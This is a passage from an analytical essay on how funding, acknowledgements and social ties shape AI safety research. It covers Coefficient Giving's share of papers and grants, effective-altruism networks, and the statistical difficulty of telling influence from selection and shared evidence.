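The tracker's makers call this a slight decline, but their totals imply a steeper one. If the 600 linked papers and the yearly counts use the same definition, about 450 of the 1,350 papers from before 2026 had a link, or one in three, and the share halved in 2026. Some of that drop may not be real, because a fixed list of organisations misses new ones, and Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, shortly before many of the 2026 papers were finished. The makers give the funder's total under its old name and do not mention the new one. Their code is public, so anyone could check whether the search included both names.

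The makers also acknowledge several limits. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy, and the language model was given only titles and abstracts. Counting only accepted conference papers leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. The search for organisations missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. The makers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models do this poorly and that people sometimes disagree.

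BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety, supported the tracker with a small grant. BlueDot has received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, 2025). The tracker's acknowledgement names only BlueDot, so searching it for either of the larger funder's names would find nothing.

### What 5% and 26% mean

About 5% of safety papers (120 of 2,300) credit Open Philanthropy, and about 26% (600 of 2,300) have at least one tracked link. Both figures are best read as lower bounds, and a few rough corrections show how far they might move.

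If the missing 10% of affiliations all belonged to papers with no other link, the 26% would rise to about 29%. If authors supported by Open Philanthropy thank it as often as the researchers in the three earlier studies reported their funding, the true number of supported papers would be between 160 and 227, or 7% to 10%. Those studies covered medicine, biotechnology and climate research, so their rates may not apply to AI risk research. The tracker attributes 48 papers primarily to MATS, a training programme that Open Philanthropy has supported. Counting these as indirectly funded would raise the 5% to at most about 7%, even if none of them thanks Open Philanthropy directly.

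A language model may also accept a link that isn't there, and the makers give no estimate of how often theirs did. Its task was easier than the one the models failed when Dalsgaard and colleagues tried them, because it only had to read a passage that already contained the name.

The 26% does not measure ties to effective altruism, because the tracker's list also includes the laboratories of large companies and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal with close links to its universities. A Google DeepMind employee counts as linked even without ties to effective altruism. Mila is also somewhat overrepresented, because the tracker's makers were lenient in crediting papers to non-corporate organisations and sometimes assigned Mila a paper that one of its members had only co-written or mentored. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which would belong on a list of funders linked to effective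 altruism, together account for at most 130 of the 600 linked papers.

The remaining 74% of papers, roughly 1,700, show that many people do safety research without visible support from the field's own institutions, but not how many of those people expect a catastrophe. The largest group of safety papers, 657 of the 2,328, is about interpretability, and another 298 are about adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. People have many reasons to work on either topic. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, and 9 are about control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

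### Industry money as a comparison

Research on funding in AI first focused on Big Tech. A 2021 paper by Abdalla and Abdalla compared Big Tech's influence on universities with that of the tobacco industry, and found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. To be consistent, anyone who discounts safety papers because of their funding would need to apply the same test to AI ethics papers.

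Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), who report the 59% figure in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted acknowledgements instead. They sorted 78,333 funder names in 49,811 Scopus-indexed papers from ten leading AI conferences. One person reviewed the most common 5% or so of names, which accounted for 74% of all funding mentions, and produced a standard list of 216 companies. Software then searched the rarer names for close matches to those companies.

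In total, 4,801 papers (10%) listed a company as a funder, 25,190 (51%) listed only public or non-profit funders, and 19,820 (40%) had no recorded funder. The share listing a company rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

They also measured insularity, the tendency of papers with one kind of funding to cite each other. For industry-funded papers, the measure is

insularity = (share of their citations that go to industry-funded papers) − (average of that share across all three groups).

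The result was 2 percentage points. Because the average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, the gap between them and the average of the other two groups is 3 points. For example, 17% of the citations in industry-funded papers might be to industry-funded work, compared with 14% in each of the other groups. The average of the three groups would then be 15%, which is 2 points below 17%.

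Gnewuch and colleagues conclude that industry-funded research is increasingly insular. But they also calculated how strongly the other two groups favoured their own kind, and both scored higher, so industry-funded papers were the least insular of the three by this measure. Without that comparison, the 2 points might support their conclusion, although they call the degree moderate, and a reader would have attributed this preference to industry funding.

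The comparison has weaknesses. Papers on language processing and computer vision make up 58% of the industry-funded group, and papers on the same subject tend to cite each other whoever funded them. The group with no recorded funder probably includes some papers by company employees, who had no outside grant to acknowledge. A stricter test would match papers by subject and move those employees' papers into the industry group.

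No one appears to have published a similar test for Open Philanthropy, though the tracker's makers suggest studying whether papers linked to safety organisations cite independent work. A useful test would compare safety papers that thank Open Philanthropy with others on the same topics that thank a government agency, a company or nobody. If papers in every group mostly cite others in the same group, finding that pattern among Open Philanthropy's grantees would be little evidence of anything specific to that funder.

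### Papers, people and dollars

How important a funder appears depends heavily on what a study counts. Three of the five invented papers used earlier thank Foundation X. Suppose Boyd's grant paid for the first two and Ford's for the last, and that the foundation gave $900,000 while the science agency behind the fourth paper gave $100,000.

| What is counted | Share linked to Foundation X |
|---|---|
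| Authors who received its money | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Authors whose every paper thanks it | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Papers that thank it | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Authors with at least one paper that thanks it | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Grant money | 90% |

Ames and Cole get a tie to the foundation because they wrote papers with Boyd, although neither received a grant. This problem grows with the number of authors. On a safety paper with 30 authors, one student's scholarship can put Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements, and a network built from that paper would tie all 30 people to the funder.

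Grant databases avoid this problem because they name the recipients. They also date the award, whereas an acknowledgement appears only when the paper does, sometimes years later. But they don't show which papers a grant produced. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The organisation also directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that total covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). AI safety received about a third of it.

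The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest based partly on best guesses from public information, compares these sums with those of other philanthropic funders. It estimates Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, a little above the funder's own figure. The next largest are Longview Philanthropy at $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million, Macroscopic at $30 million, Schmidt Sciences at $10 million and Manifund at $6 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for 74% of the six funders' combined total using the bulletin's estimate, or 71% using the funder's own figure. Some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another.

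Counting grants changes the picture again. Manifund, an open platform on which many people can recommend grants, made 234 in 2025, more than Coefficient Giving's 226. Its average grant was about $26,000, against about $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving. Depending on the measure, the same funder looks marginal or dominant:

| What is counted | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 5% |
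| Grants by the four funders with published counts, 2025 | 39% |
| Dollars from the six funders, 2025 | 71–74% |
| Thanks to the three philanthropies the tracker reports | 87% |

The highest and lowest figures, 87% and 5%, both come from the tracker's count of 120. The first is a share of the 138 acknowledgements of philanthropic funders, and the second is a share of all 2,300 papers. Both are accurate, so critics and defenders could each quote the one that supports their case.

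Several things help explain why a funder with over 70% of the philanthropic money appears in so few papers. The bulletin leaves out spending by companies, universities and most governments, which employ many of the people who publish at these conferences. Much of the philanthropic money goes to training, policy work and new organisations, which may produce few conference papers. Most of the money committed in 2026 will also lead to papers only in 2027 or later, if at all.

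Papers also differ in how many people read them. Gnewuch and colleagues report average citation counts which imply that industry-funded papers, 10% of the total, received about 22% of the citations. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for Open Philanthropy's grantees. If their papers are among the most widely read in AI safety, the 5% figure understates the funder's prominence in the literature.

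None of these counts measures how much a researcher depends on a funder. Dependence is closer to how much of their income they would lose if the funder withdrew, and how easily they could replace it. A tenured professor with a $500,000 grant may depend on it less than an independent researcher does on $30,000. Coefficient Giving recognises the concentration of funding as a problem. In 2025 it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and reported that many of its top grantees wanted no single source to provide most of their money.

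### Money that leaves no acknowledgement

Salaries are the largest omission from funding acknowledgements. People rarely thank their employer in a paper, and *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) notes that acknowledgements may largely ignore support from the authors' own institutions. Someone employed by an AI company can therefore publish for years without acknowledging any funding. The tracker would find this person by their affiliation, but a study based only on acknowledgements would class their papers as unfunded.

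The same gap hides philanthropic money when a funder supports a whole organisation. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its researchers may list FAR.AI as their affiliation without naming its funders. Coefficient Giving has recently favoured large grants of this kind. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The Resolution grant is almost half of what the funder committed to AI safety in 2025. It is a single entry in a grant database and may not appear in the acknowledgements of future papers.

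Pooled funds make the source of money harder to see. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million for alignment research when it announced its first 60 grants. The project's backers include governments, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. An author who thanks "the Alignment Project" has correctly named the funder, but a search of the acknowledgements for Anthropic would find no tie. It is unclear whether this funding should count as one, since the author may never have dealt with the company.

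Fellowships and scholarships often support people entering a field, before they have published anything in it. Open Philanthropy has funded doctoral study and career changes into AI safety. A researcher who received such a grant in 2019 has no reason to mention it in a paper on a new project in 2026. But the early grant may be far more relevant to how the researcher came to a belief than the grant behind the latest paper. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) finds that authors seem to vary in whether they declare past funding, special access to data and collaboration with companies, even though most know they should report payments and shares.

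Some support comes as computing time. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million in 2025, covered access to companies' models and rented computers as well as salaries and start-up money for new academic laboratories. Companies can also give researchers access to their models directly. Researchers might acknowledge such help without stating its value, or not mention it, even though an experiment on a large model may be impossible without it.

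Money that researchers only hope to receive may also influence them, and acknowledgements don't record it. The 2025 call at first asked for only a 300-word expression of interest, and it invited people who had barely thought about the listed topics. The prospect of funding has since grown. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026. Only part of that money would go to AI safety, but a young researcher choosing a subject could reasonably take it into account.

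This expected money ties the field to the companies it studies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, depend heavily on AI, and asks how much a crash in AI companies' value would reduce safety funding. A researcher hoping for a grant from this wealth might feel pressure to take catastrophic risk seriously, because the donors do, or to soften criticism of the companies whose shares pay for the grants. Funders' records of applications, including rejected ones, would show who had sought the money, but most are private.

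## Ties through jobs, training and forums

Coauthorship and funding acknowledgements can miss close ties, such as those between two researchers who shared an office for three years. Most evidence about such ties in AI safety comes from interviews, observation and journalism. These accounts are good evidence that a close-knit community exists, but none includes a count of its ties or a comparison with another field, so they can't show that people who fear a catastrophe are unusually well connected.

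### Ties that leave no trace in a paper

*Building the field of AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, lists places where people enter the field or meet others in it, including FAR.AI's alignment workshops, university groups such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, and the coworking spaces Constellation and LISA. According to the post, podcasts and other public projects are often someone's first introduction to the topic.

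Jobs and marriages are better documented in public sources. In its December 2025 article on insularity, Transformer traces the connections of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, another EA-linked funder and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later joined the US government's AI standards centre. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. A diagram would show this marriage and METR's hiring as the same kind of link, although the marriage is much weaker evidence of what a METR researcher believes.

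Some people in the field publish little because they are already well connected. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding machine learning conferences and journals, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Co-authorship studies have the least data on such people, whose working relationships may be the closest in the field.

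Hiring and forum membership also create ties between researchers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone already known was much easier than hiring "a random person". To join the Alignment Forum, an author must earn significant trust from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. A membership list would therefore reflect whom existing members trust, and some of the agreement among members may come from the admission process.

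### An epistemic community

The most detailed academic account is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Shared methods can make people's errors correlated.

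*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, a description of a group based on observing what its members do. Ahmed and colleagues examined four sites of activity:

- web forums and career advice, through which people find the community and plan their working lives around it;
- forecasting of when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do;
- AI safety research papers;
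- prize competitions.

They conclude that these activities reinforce one another and sustain the community, and that its members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations give it a lasting voice in the wider debate about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that they also describe a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that members will all come to think alike.

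Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models and reads forum papers in the evenings. If the student's employer doesn't publish the work, the student has no co-authors, references or funding acknowledgements. A bibliometric study would miss them, although the community shaped most of their career.

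Observation can also show what a tie means to the people who have it, who may hold only some of the associated beliefs or none. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who took money from the FTX Future Fund to get out of a semester's teaching. They saw it as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. The fund was the philanthropic project of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later jailed for fraud. Ahmed also kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who said they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

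Other people hide their ties to EA. Ahmed and colleagues saw forum posts that advised readers to play down or omit a project's connection to EA. A count based on public profiles would miss these hidden ties, and nobody knows how many there are.

Interviews can also suggest why two groups rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller attribute the scarcity of joint papers between AI safety and AI ethics to researchers' preference for their own side. The experts interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) instead said that the two fields' goals are aligned, but that people struggle to reach the right experts on the other side. One said that connecting experts in human-centred AI with people interested in the subject "is not easy". These interviews are a reason to doubt Roytburg and Miller's explanation, but they don't prove the alternative, because people who agree to such an interview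 may be unusually keen on cooperation.

Ethnography can't measure how common these ties are. Ahmed and colleagues chose sites where the community gathers, so a worried engineer who had never visited a forum was unlikely to appear in the study. They also chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth. Under their definition, epidemiologists or tax economists might also count as an epistemic community. The paper supports the claim that such a community exists in AI safety, but it doesn't show whether that community is more closely connected than others or what share of concerned researchers belong to it.

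The study also comes from a connected group. It appeared in a special issue that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited. *Introduction for the special issue* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024) argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed each other's papers. A reader who discounts safety research because its authors review and cite their friends should discount this study for the same reason, though these ties don't make its findings wrong.

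Ahmed's later work examines how the community's ideas reach the press. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropic funders pay to place journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that roughly a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Such coverage could persuade readers without creating a tie that a network map would show.

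### The field as its own members describe it

Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so a map of the field would have to include the outlet. Transformer's article presents the field's insularity as partly a practical choice. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for the pace of AI. Researchers therefore built their own system for training people, funding them and sharing results. The article argues that, as a result, ideas get too little scrutiny and research concentrates on a few topics.

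One example is mechanistic interpretability. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to the subject don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, a few influential people can steer what a close community works on. But this criticism also shows that a prominent, well-connected member of the field can still disagree publicly with the others.

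The article also quotes Summerfield and colleagues on the overlapping authorship of papers about AI scheming. In the original paper, the remark is part of a warning about motivated reasoning. They say the papers come "mostly (but not exclusively)" from a group of overlapping authors whose community has argued that human-level and superhuman AI could arrive soon. They don't name these authors, count the papers or offer network data. They also say they take the risk seriously and therefore want better evidence.

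The remark may well be true, but it lacks a baseline. Summerfield and colleagues criticise scheming studies for reporting that models misbehave without working out how often this would happen by chance. The same objection applies to the remark, because a new research topic usually starts with a few people who write several papers each. It would be easy to list who wrote the scheming papers that Summerfield and colleagues review, count how many names appear more than once, and do the same for an equal number of early papers on another new topic.

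The history of ape-language research also complicates the case against insiders. The psychologist Herb Terrace joined the field as an enthusiast, hoping that a chimpanzee called Nim would one day act as an interpreter in the African jungle. Terrace then recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Funding collapsed after he published the result. By any measure of ties, Terrace was one of the least independent judges available, but he found the problem because he used a method that could show he was wrong.

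### Maps of effective altruism's connections

The best-known maps of these ties come from journalists. In December 2023 VentureBeat published an article about a mistake its reporter had made the week before. The reporter had presented three interviewees as unconnected sources, without mentioning their links to effective altruism. They were Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote a report from the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank. All three were worried about the theft of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model.

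Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a co-author of its report, also sat on the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the report and Nevo's research centre. These ties matter because a reader who sees a company and a think tank raise the same alarm will assume that they are two separate sources.

However, the seven connections listed in the article differ greatly in strength. Clinton helped to run an information security book club for people who consider themselves "EA-aligned", which is good evidence of personal involvement. Clinton's talk at a half-day event with EA funding is weaker evidence. The article also lists a large grant to a Georgetown University centre where none of the three interviewees worked. The last connection is a recommendation by 80,000 Hours that people consider careers in information security, which isn't tied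 to any particular person.

Nevo replied that the connections were unsurprising, because effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups discussing AI safety and security. Anyone who had worked on the subject for a significant time therefore had "a decent chance" of having interacted with them. A comment on the EA Forum post *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* makes the similar point that effective altruists probably started most of the early AI safety organisations, because so few other people worked on the subject then, and that outsiders therefore see those organisations as part of the movement.

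In a follow-up in January 2024, VentureBeat interviewed people outside the EA movement, which gives a rough comparison. Two rival AI companies, Cohere and AI21 Labs, also kept their model weights secret, but for commercial reasons, so protecting weights is not by itself a sign of EA influence. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst did not think that large language models pose an existential threat, and AI21's co-founder Yoav Shoham complained of "less grounded fear-mongering". Their views fit the idea that fear of catastrophe goes with ties to the movement, but two executives with a commercial interest in AI are not a representative sample.

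Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, told VentureBeat that many officials had worked on AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington, and that they had tracked its risks independently. Beall's company sells AI testing and education and says it has taken no philanthropic money. His claim is about AI risks in general, not necessarily human extinction, and dated government documents would be better evidence than an interview.

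### How a small field fills up with ties

Nevo's reply is an argument about base rates, meaning how common something is in the whole population under study. If most people who have spent ten years on AI security have met effective altruists, such a contact is weak evidence about any one of them.

The effect grows with time. If everyone in the field has a 15% chance each year of forming some link to the movement, whatever they believe, about 28% will have a link after two years and 80% after ten. Journalists and governments usually consult people with long experience, so these experts will look more connected than the average researcher.

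The chance of finding a link also grows with the number of places a journalist looks. If seven kinds of link each occur independently in 25% of concerned researchers and 20% of unconcerned ones, any one link is 1.25 times as common among the concerned. But 87% of the concerned and 79% of the unconcerned will have at least one of the seven, a ratio of only 1.1. Counting any link therefore makes most researchers in both groups look connected and weakens the evidence.

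Events produce ties even faster. If a map links everyone who attended a 50-person workshop, it gains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 ties, though most of those pairs may never have spoken. It would take more than 120 papers with five authors each to create as many.

Indirect ties connect even more people. In a field of 1,000 people where everyone attends two such workshops of 50 people, assigned at random, each person shares a workshop with about 96 others. Only about one pair in ten has a direct tie, but more than 99% of pairs are at most two steps apart, because they almost always share a contact. If every workshop includes a Coefficient Giving employee, everyone in the field has a direct tie to the funder. Real invitations aren't random, and the 99% would be lower if people kept attending the same events with the same friends. Even so, most people in a field of this size would be within two steps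 of the funder, including those who dismiss the risk.

The base-rate argument shows that a link to effective altruism is poor evidence that the movement persuaded someone, but not that the person reached the view alone. If nearly everyone with long experience of AI security has had contact with effective altruists, independence is also harder to demonstrate, because few experienced people can cite a lack of contact as evidence of it.

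### What would make a map informative

A useful map would date every tie. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Matheny's term on Anthropic's trust was due to end in December 2023, but an undated map would show both men as still serving. Dates can also rule out some claims of influence. Politico reported that RAND researchers helped shape the rules on AI in a 2023 White House executive order. Nevo told VentureBeat that the order's provisions on model weights had already appeared in voluntary commitments made months before the RAND report. If so, the report cannot have been the source of those provisions, although earlier conversations could have been.

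The map would also show the strength of each tie. Hours spent together are a crude but usable measure. A half-day event gives people four or five hours together, and a shared office more than a thousand a year. Group size also matters. Under the Columbia students' weighting, 1/√(n − 1), each tie from the workshop has a strength of 1/7, and the whole event adds 175 units instead of 1,225. Fractional counting, which divides by n − 1, reduces the total to 25. The right figure depends on how much the participants talked to each other, so choosing one would require asking them.

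Finally, the map needs a comparison field of similar size, age and geographical concentration, such as quantum computing, because small fields are often close-knit. Transformer points out that academics marry each other so often that there is a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty couples have in finding jobs at the same university. If new staff at AI safety organisations were far more likely than new staff in quantum computing to know someone at their organisation before joining, critics would have a much stronger case that AI safety is unusually closed.

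That comparison would show how tight the community is, but not whether its members are more worried than other people. For that, the researchers would also need a matched group of unconcerned people, as in a co-authorship study. Interviews would help fill gaps in the public record. If some projects play down their links to EA, a map based on public profiles would undercount those links, perhaps by more than a similar map would in a field where nobody has a reason to hide ties.

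## Influence, selection and shared evidence can produce the same network

A network map with dated ties and a comparison field might show that researchers concerned about AI risk know one another unusually well. Three explanations could each produce that network. The concern may have spread from person to person, as critics would probably conclude. Concerned people may have sought each other out. Or they may work in the same few places and have seen the same alarming results there. These explanations imply different numbers of independent opinions.

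### Three causal stories

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. For two researchers, Ann and Ben, who share a tie, the diagrams in words are:

- Influence: Ben's belief → Ann's belief. Ben, who may be a colleague, a teacher or a funder, persuades Ann through the tie.
- Selection: Ann's belief → tie ← Ben's belief. The two already agreed, and for that reason they began to work together or one funded the other.
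- Shared evidence: advances in AI → Ann's belief, and advances in AI → Ben's belief. Both would have become concerned without the other.

Shared evidence produces a cluster only if connected people see more of the same evidence than strangers do. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding and describes it as nearly ubiquitous in social networks. For example, colleagues at an AI company work together and see test results for unreleased models before outsiders do.

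Suppose a field has 100 ties between researchers, half of whom are concerned about AI risk. If ties were unrelated to beliefs, about 50 of them would join people who agree.

- Under influence, all 100 ties form at random, and in 60 of them one person then brings the other round, as often towards concern as away from it.
- Under selection, 60 ties form because the two people already agree, and 40 form at random.
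- Under shared evidence, the two people in 60 of the ties base their opinions on the same experiment, which is alarming half the time. In the other 40 they make up their minds separately.

Influence, selection and shared evidence each produce a network in which 60 ties join people who agree, as do half of the other 40. Of the 100 ties, 40 join two concerned people, 40 join two unconcerned people and 20 join one of each. Homophily is 80% in all three cases, and shuffling the labels gives a baseline of about 50%. A null model can therefore show that the clustering is not due to chance, but not which process caused it.

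The three explanations differ in how much evidence the agreement provides. Under selection, two concerned people who reached their views separately may provide two independent pieces of evidence. Under influence, the person who was persuaded adds only as much evidence as their own checking of the reasons provides. Under shared evidence, both will be wrong if the experiment was misleading. Real clusters probably involve all three.

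### Why ordinary network data cannot isolate influence

Dates can rule out a researcher's later belief as an influence on a friend's earlier one, but Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that dates are not enough to distinguish influence from selection or shared evidence. They begin with the question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspired him, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is about to collapse.

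The difficult case is a trait that nobody has recorded and that affects both friendships and behaviour. For AI risk, it might be a willingness to take abstract arguments seriously. Shalizi and Thomas's argument then has three steps:

1. A friend's belief in 2020 gives some information about whether the friend has the trait.
2. Because people with the trait tend to befriend each other, the friend's trait gives some information about the researcher's.
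3. The researcher's trait gives some information about what the researcher will believe in 2022.

The friend's earlier belief therefore predicts the researcher's later one even if they have never discussed AI. Suppose that half of all researchers have the trait, that 60% of those with it and 20% of those without it become concerned, and that 80% of friendships join two people who both have it or both lack it.

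| | Friend became concerned in 2020 | Friend did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the friend has the trait | 75% | 33% |
| Chance that the researcher has it | 65% | 40% |
| Chance that the researcher is concerned in 2022 | 46% | 36% |

Nobody in the example has persuaded anyone, but persuasion could produce the same gap of ten percentage points in a field without the trait. Statisticians call an effect unidentifiable when different causal processes would generate exactly the same data, so that researchers could not tell the processes apart even with an unlimited sample.

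Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem remains even if the analyst controls for the researcher's own earlier belief, tracks how friendships change or adds a third acquaintance. Controlling for recorded traits, such as age or subject, helps only if they capture everything in the hidden trait that affects belief, or everything in it that affects friendship. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* adds that collecting such rich data is expensive and generally requires close control over the process.

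One-way ties do not solve the problem either. Some earlier researchers reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, any influence should run from Joey to Ian, so a stronger statistical effect in that direction would be a sign of influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. The effect was still stronger in the expected direction about 77% of the time, whereas an unbiased test would have given 50%. The same objection applies to citations, which also run one way.

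In a less familiar counterpart to their result, influence makes a trait look important when it isn't. In another simulation, people in two social groups choose between two options by tossing a coin, then repeatedly copy a random neighbour. Most neighbours belong to the same group, so each group drifts towards one option, and a survey would find that group membership correlates with the choice. Similarly, if language-model researchers worry more about AI risk than roboticists do, the reason may be their subject, or just whom each group happened to copy.

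Shalizi and Thomas suggest partial solutions, such as estimating the largest effect that hidden traits could produce, or using network clusters as a stand-in for those traits. In a 2023 paper included in Shalizi's reading list, *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, he and Edward McFowland develop a related idea, inferring people's hidden positions from the network itself. Such methods depend on the network revealing the trait that matters.

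The economist Charles Manski had identified a similar difficulty for whole groups. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) shows that researchers cannot determine whether a group's average behaviour affects its members unless they already know who belongs to which group. In AI risk, even group membership is disputed, since a person's reference group might be effective altruism, AI safety or everyone who trains neural networks. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) explains why he called this the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, and knows nothing of optics, cannot tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person or something else moves both.

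Manski advises starting with what the data show without any assumptions, even if that is only a range. In the example of 100 ties, the 20 mixed ties involve no successful persuasion, but any of the other 80 might, so persuasion explains the agreement in between 0 and 80 ties. If records show that in 50 of the 80 both people had stated their views before they met, the upper limit falls to 30.

### How a field can shift although nobody changes their mind

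Researchers accused of being influenced by their funders often reply that they held their views before they received any money. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses a case from medicine and a mathematical model to show that a field can still be biased even if this is true of all of them.

The case concerns drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors hoped would also prevent heart attacks. A cautious group at Harvard tested whether patients taking them survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular heartbeats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and became influential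 without changing his methods. The quick measure became the default, even for researchers without company money. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Estimates of the deaths they caused run to tens of thousands or more.

Critics could object that money had unconsciously swayed the doctors, so Holman and Bruner built a model in which that can't happen. Twenty simulated researchers compare two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. In each round they test the treatment they think is better, then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule using their own results and their neighbours'. The researchers use different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look more successful than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, with productive researchers more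 likely to be copied.

A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overestimates the worse treatment's success rate by more than three points. If everyone runs 75 trials per round and the company funds 100 more for each of five people, those five run 875 of the 2,000 trials. When one of the others leaves, the newcomer has about a 45% chance of learning a funded researcher's method, although only about a quarter of the remaining researchers have funding.

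The community became less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more money made this worse. No simulated researcher adjusted a belief to please the company. The effect disappeared only when all the researchers started with the same methods, because the company then had nobody to select.

Holman and Bruner also added an independent agency that funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials. A researcher who could run 60 trials alone, and runs 20 more with company money, qualifies for the agency's support, while an equally able colleague without company funding does not. This well-meant policy made the community less accurate, but accuracy improved when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging who was productive.

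### Philanthropic money and the people it finds

The philosopher David Thorstad has made a similar argument about effective altruism. In *Epistemics* (2023), he sketches three distortions that large philanthropic spending can cause, to be developed later. Money can make a topic look more authoritative by buying prestige, for instance through institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. It can draw scholars to a topic they would not otherwise have chosen. And it can skew published opinion towards funders' beliefs, either because scholars want to please funders or because funders "seek out and reward work that resonates with them".

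In the mechanism Holman and Bruner describe, funders reward work that appeals to them, which requires no dishonesty. It is unclear how much this has shaped AI safety. Only about 5% of safety papers at the main conferences acknowledge Open Philanthropy, so any large effect would probably have come through training programmes, new organisations and the students of early grantees.

Defenders can reply that funders may have found people who are right. In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a blogger who now works for Forethought, a research organisation, recalls wondering whether the movement had adopted its ideas because they were accurate or because members copied one another. The blogger became increasingly impressed with the leaders' decisions while getting to know them. This is an insider's testimony, and people tend to be impressed by those who share their views. But the defenders'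 reply has some force against Holman and Bruner, who assume that the company favours the worse treatment. A funder who favoured the better one would presumably push the community towards the truth.

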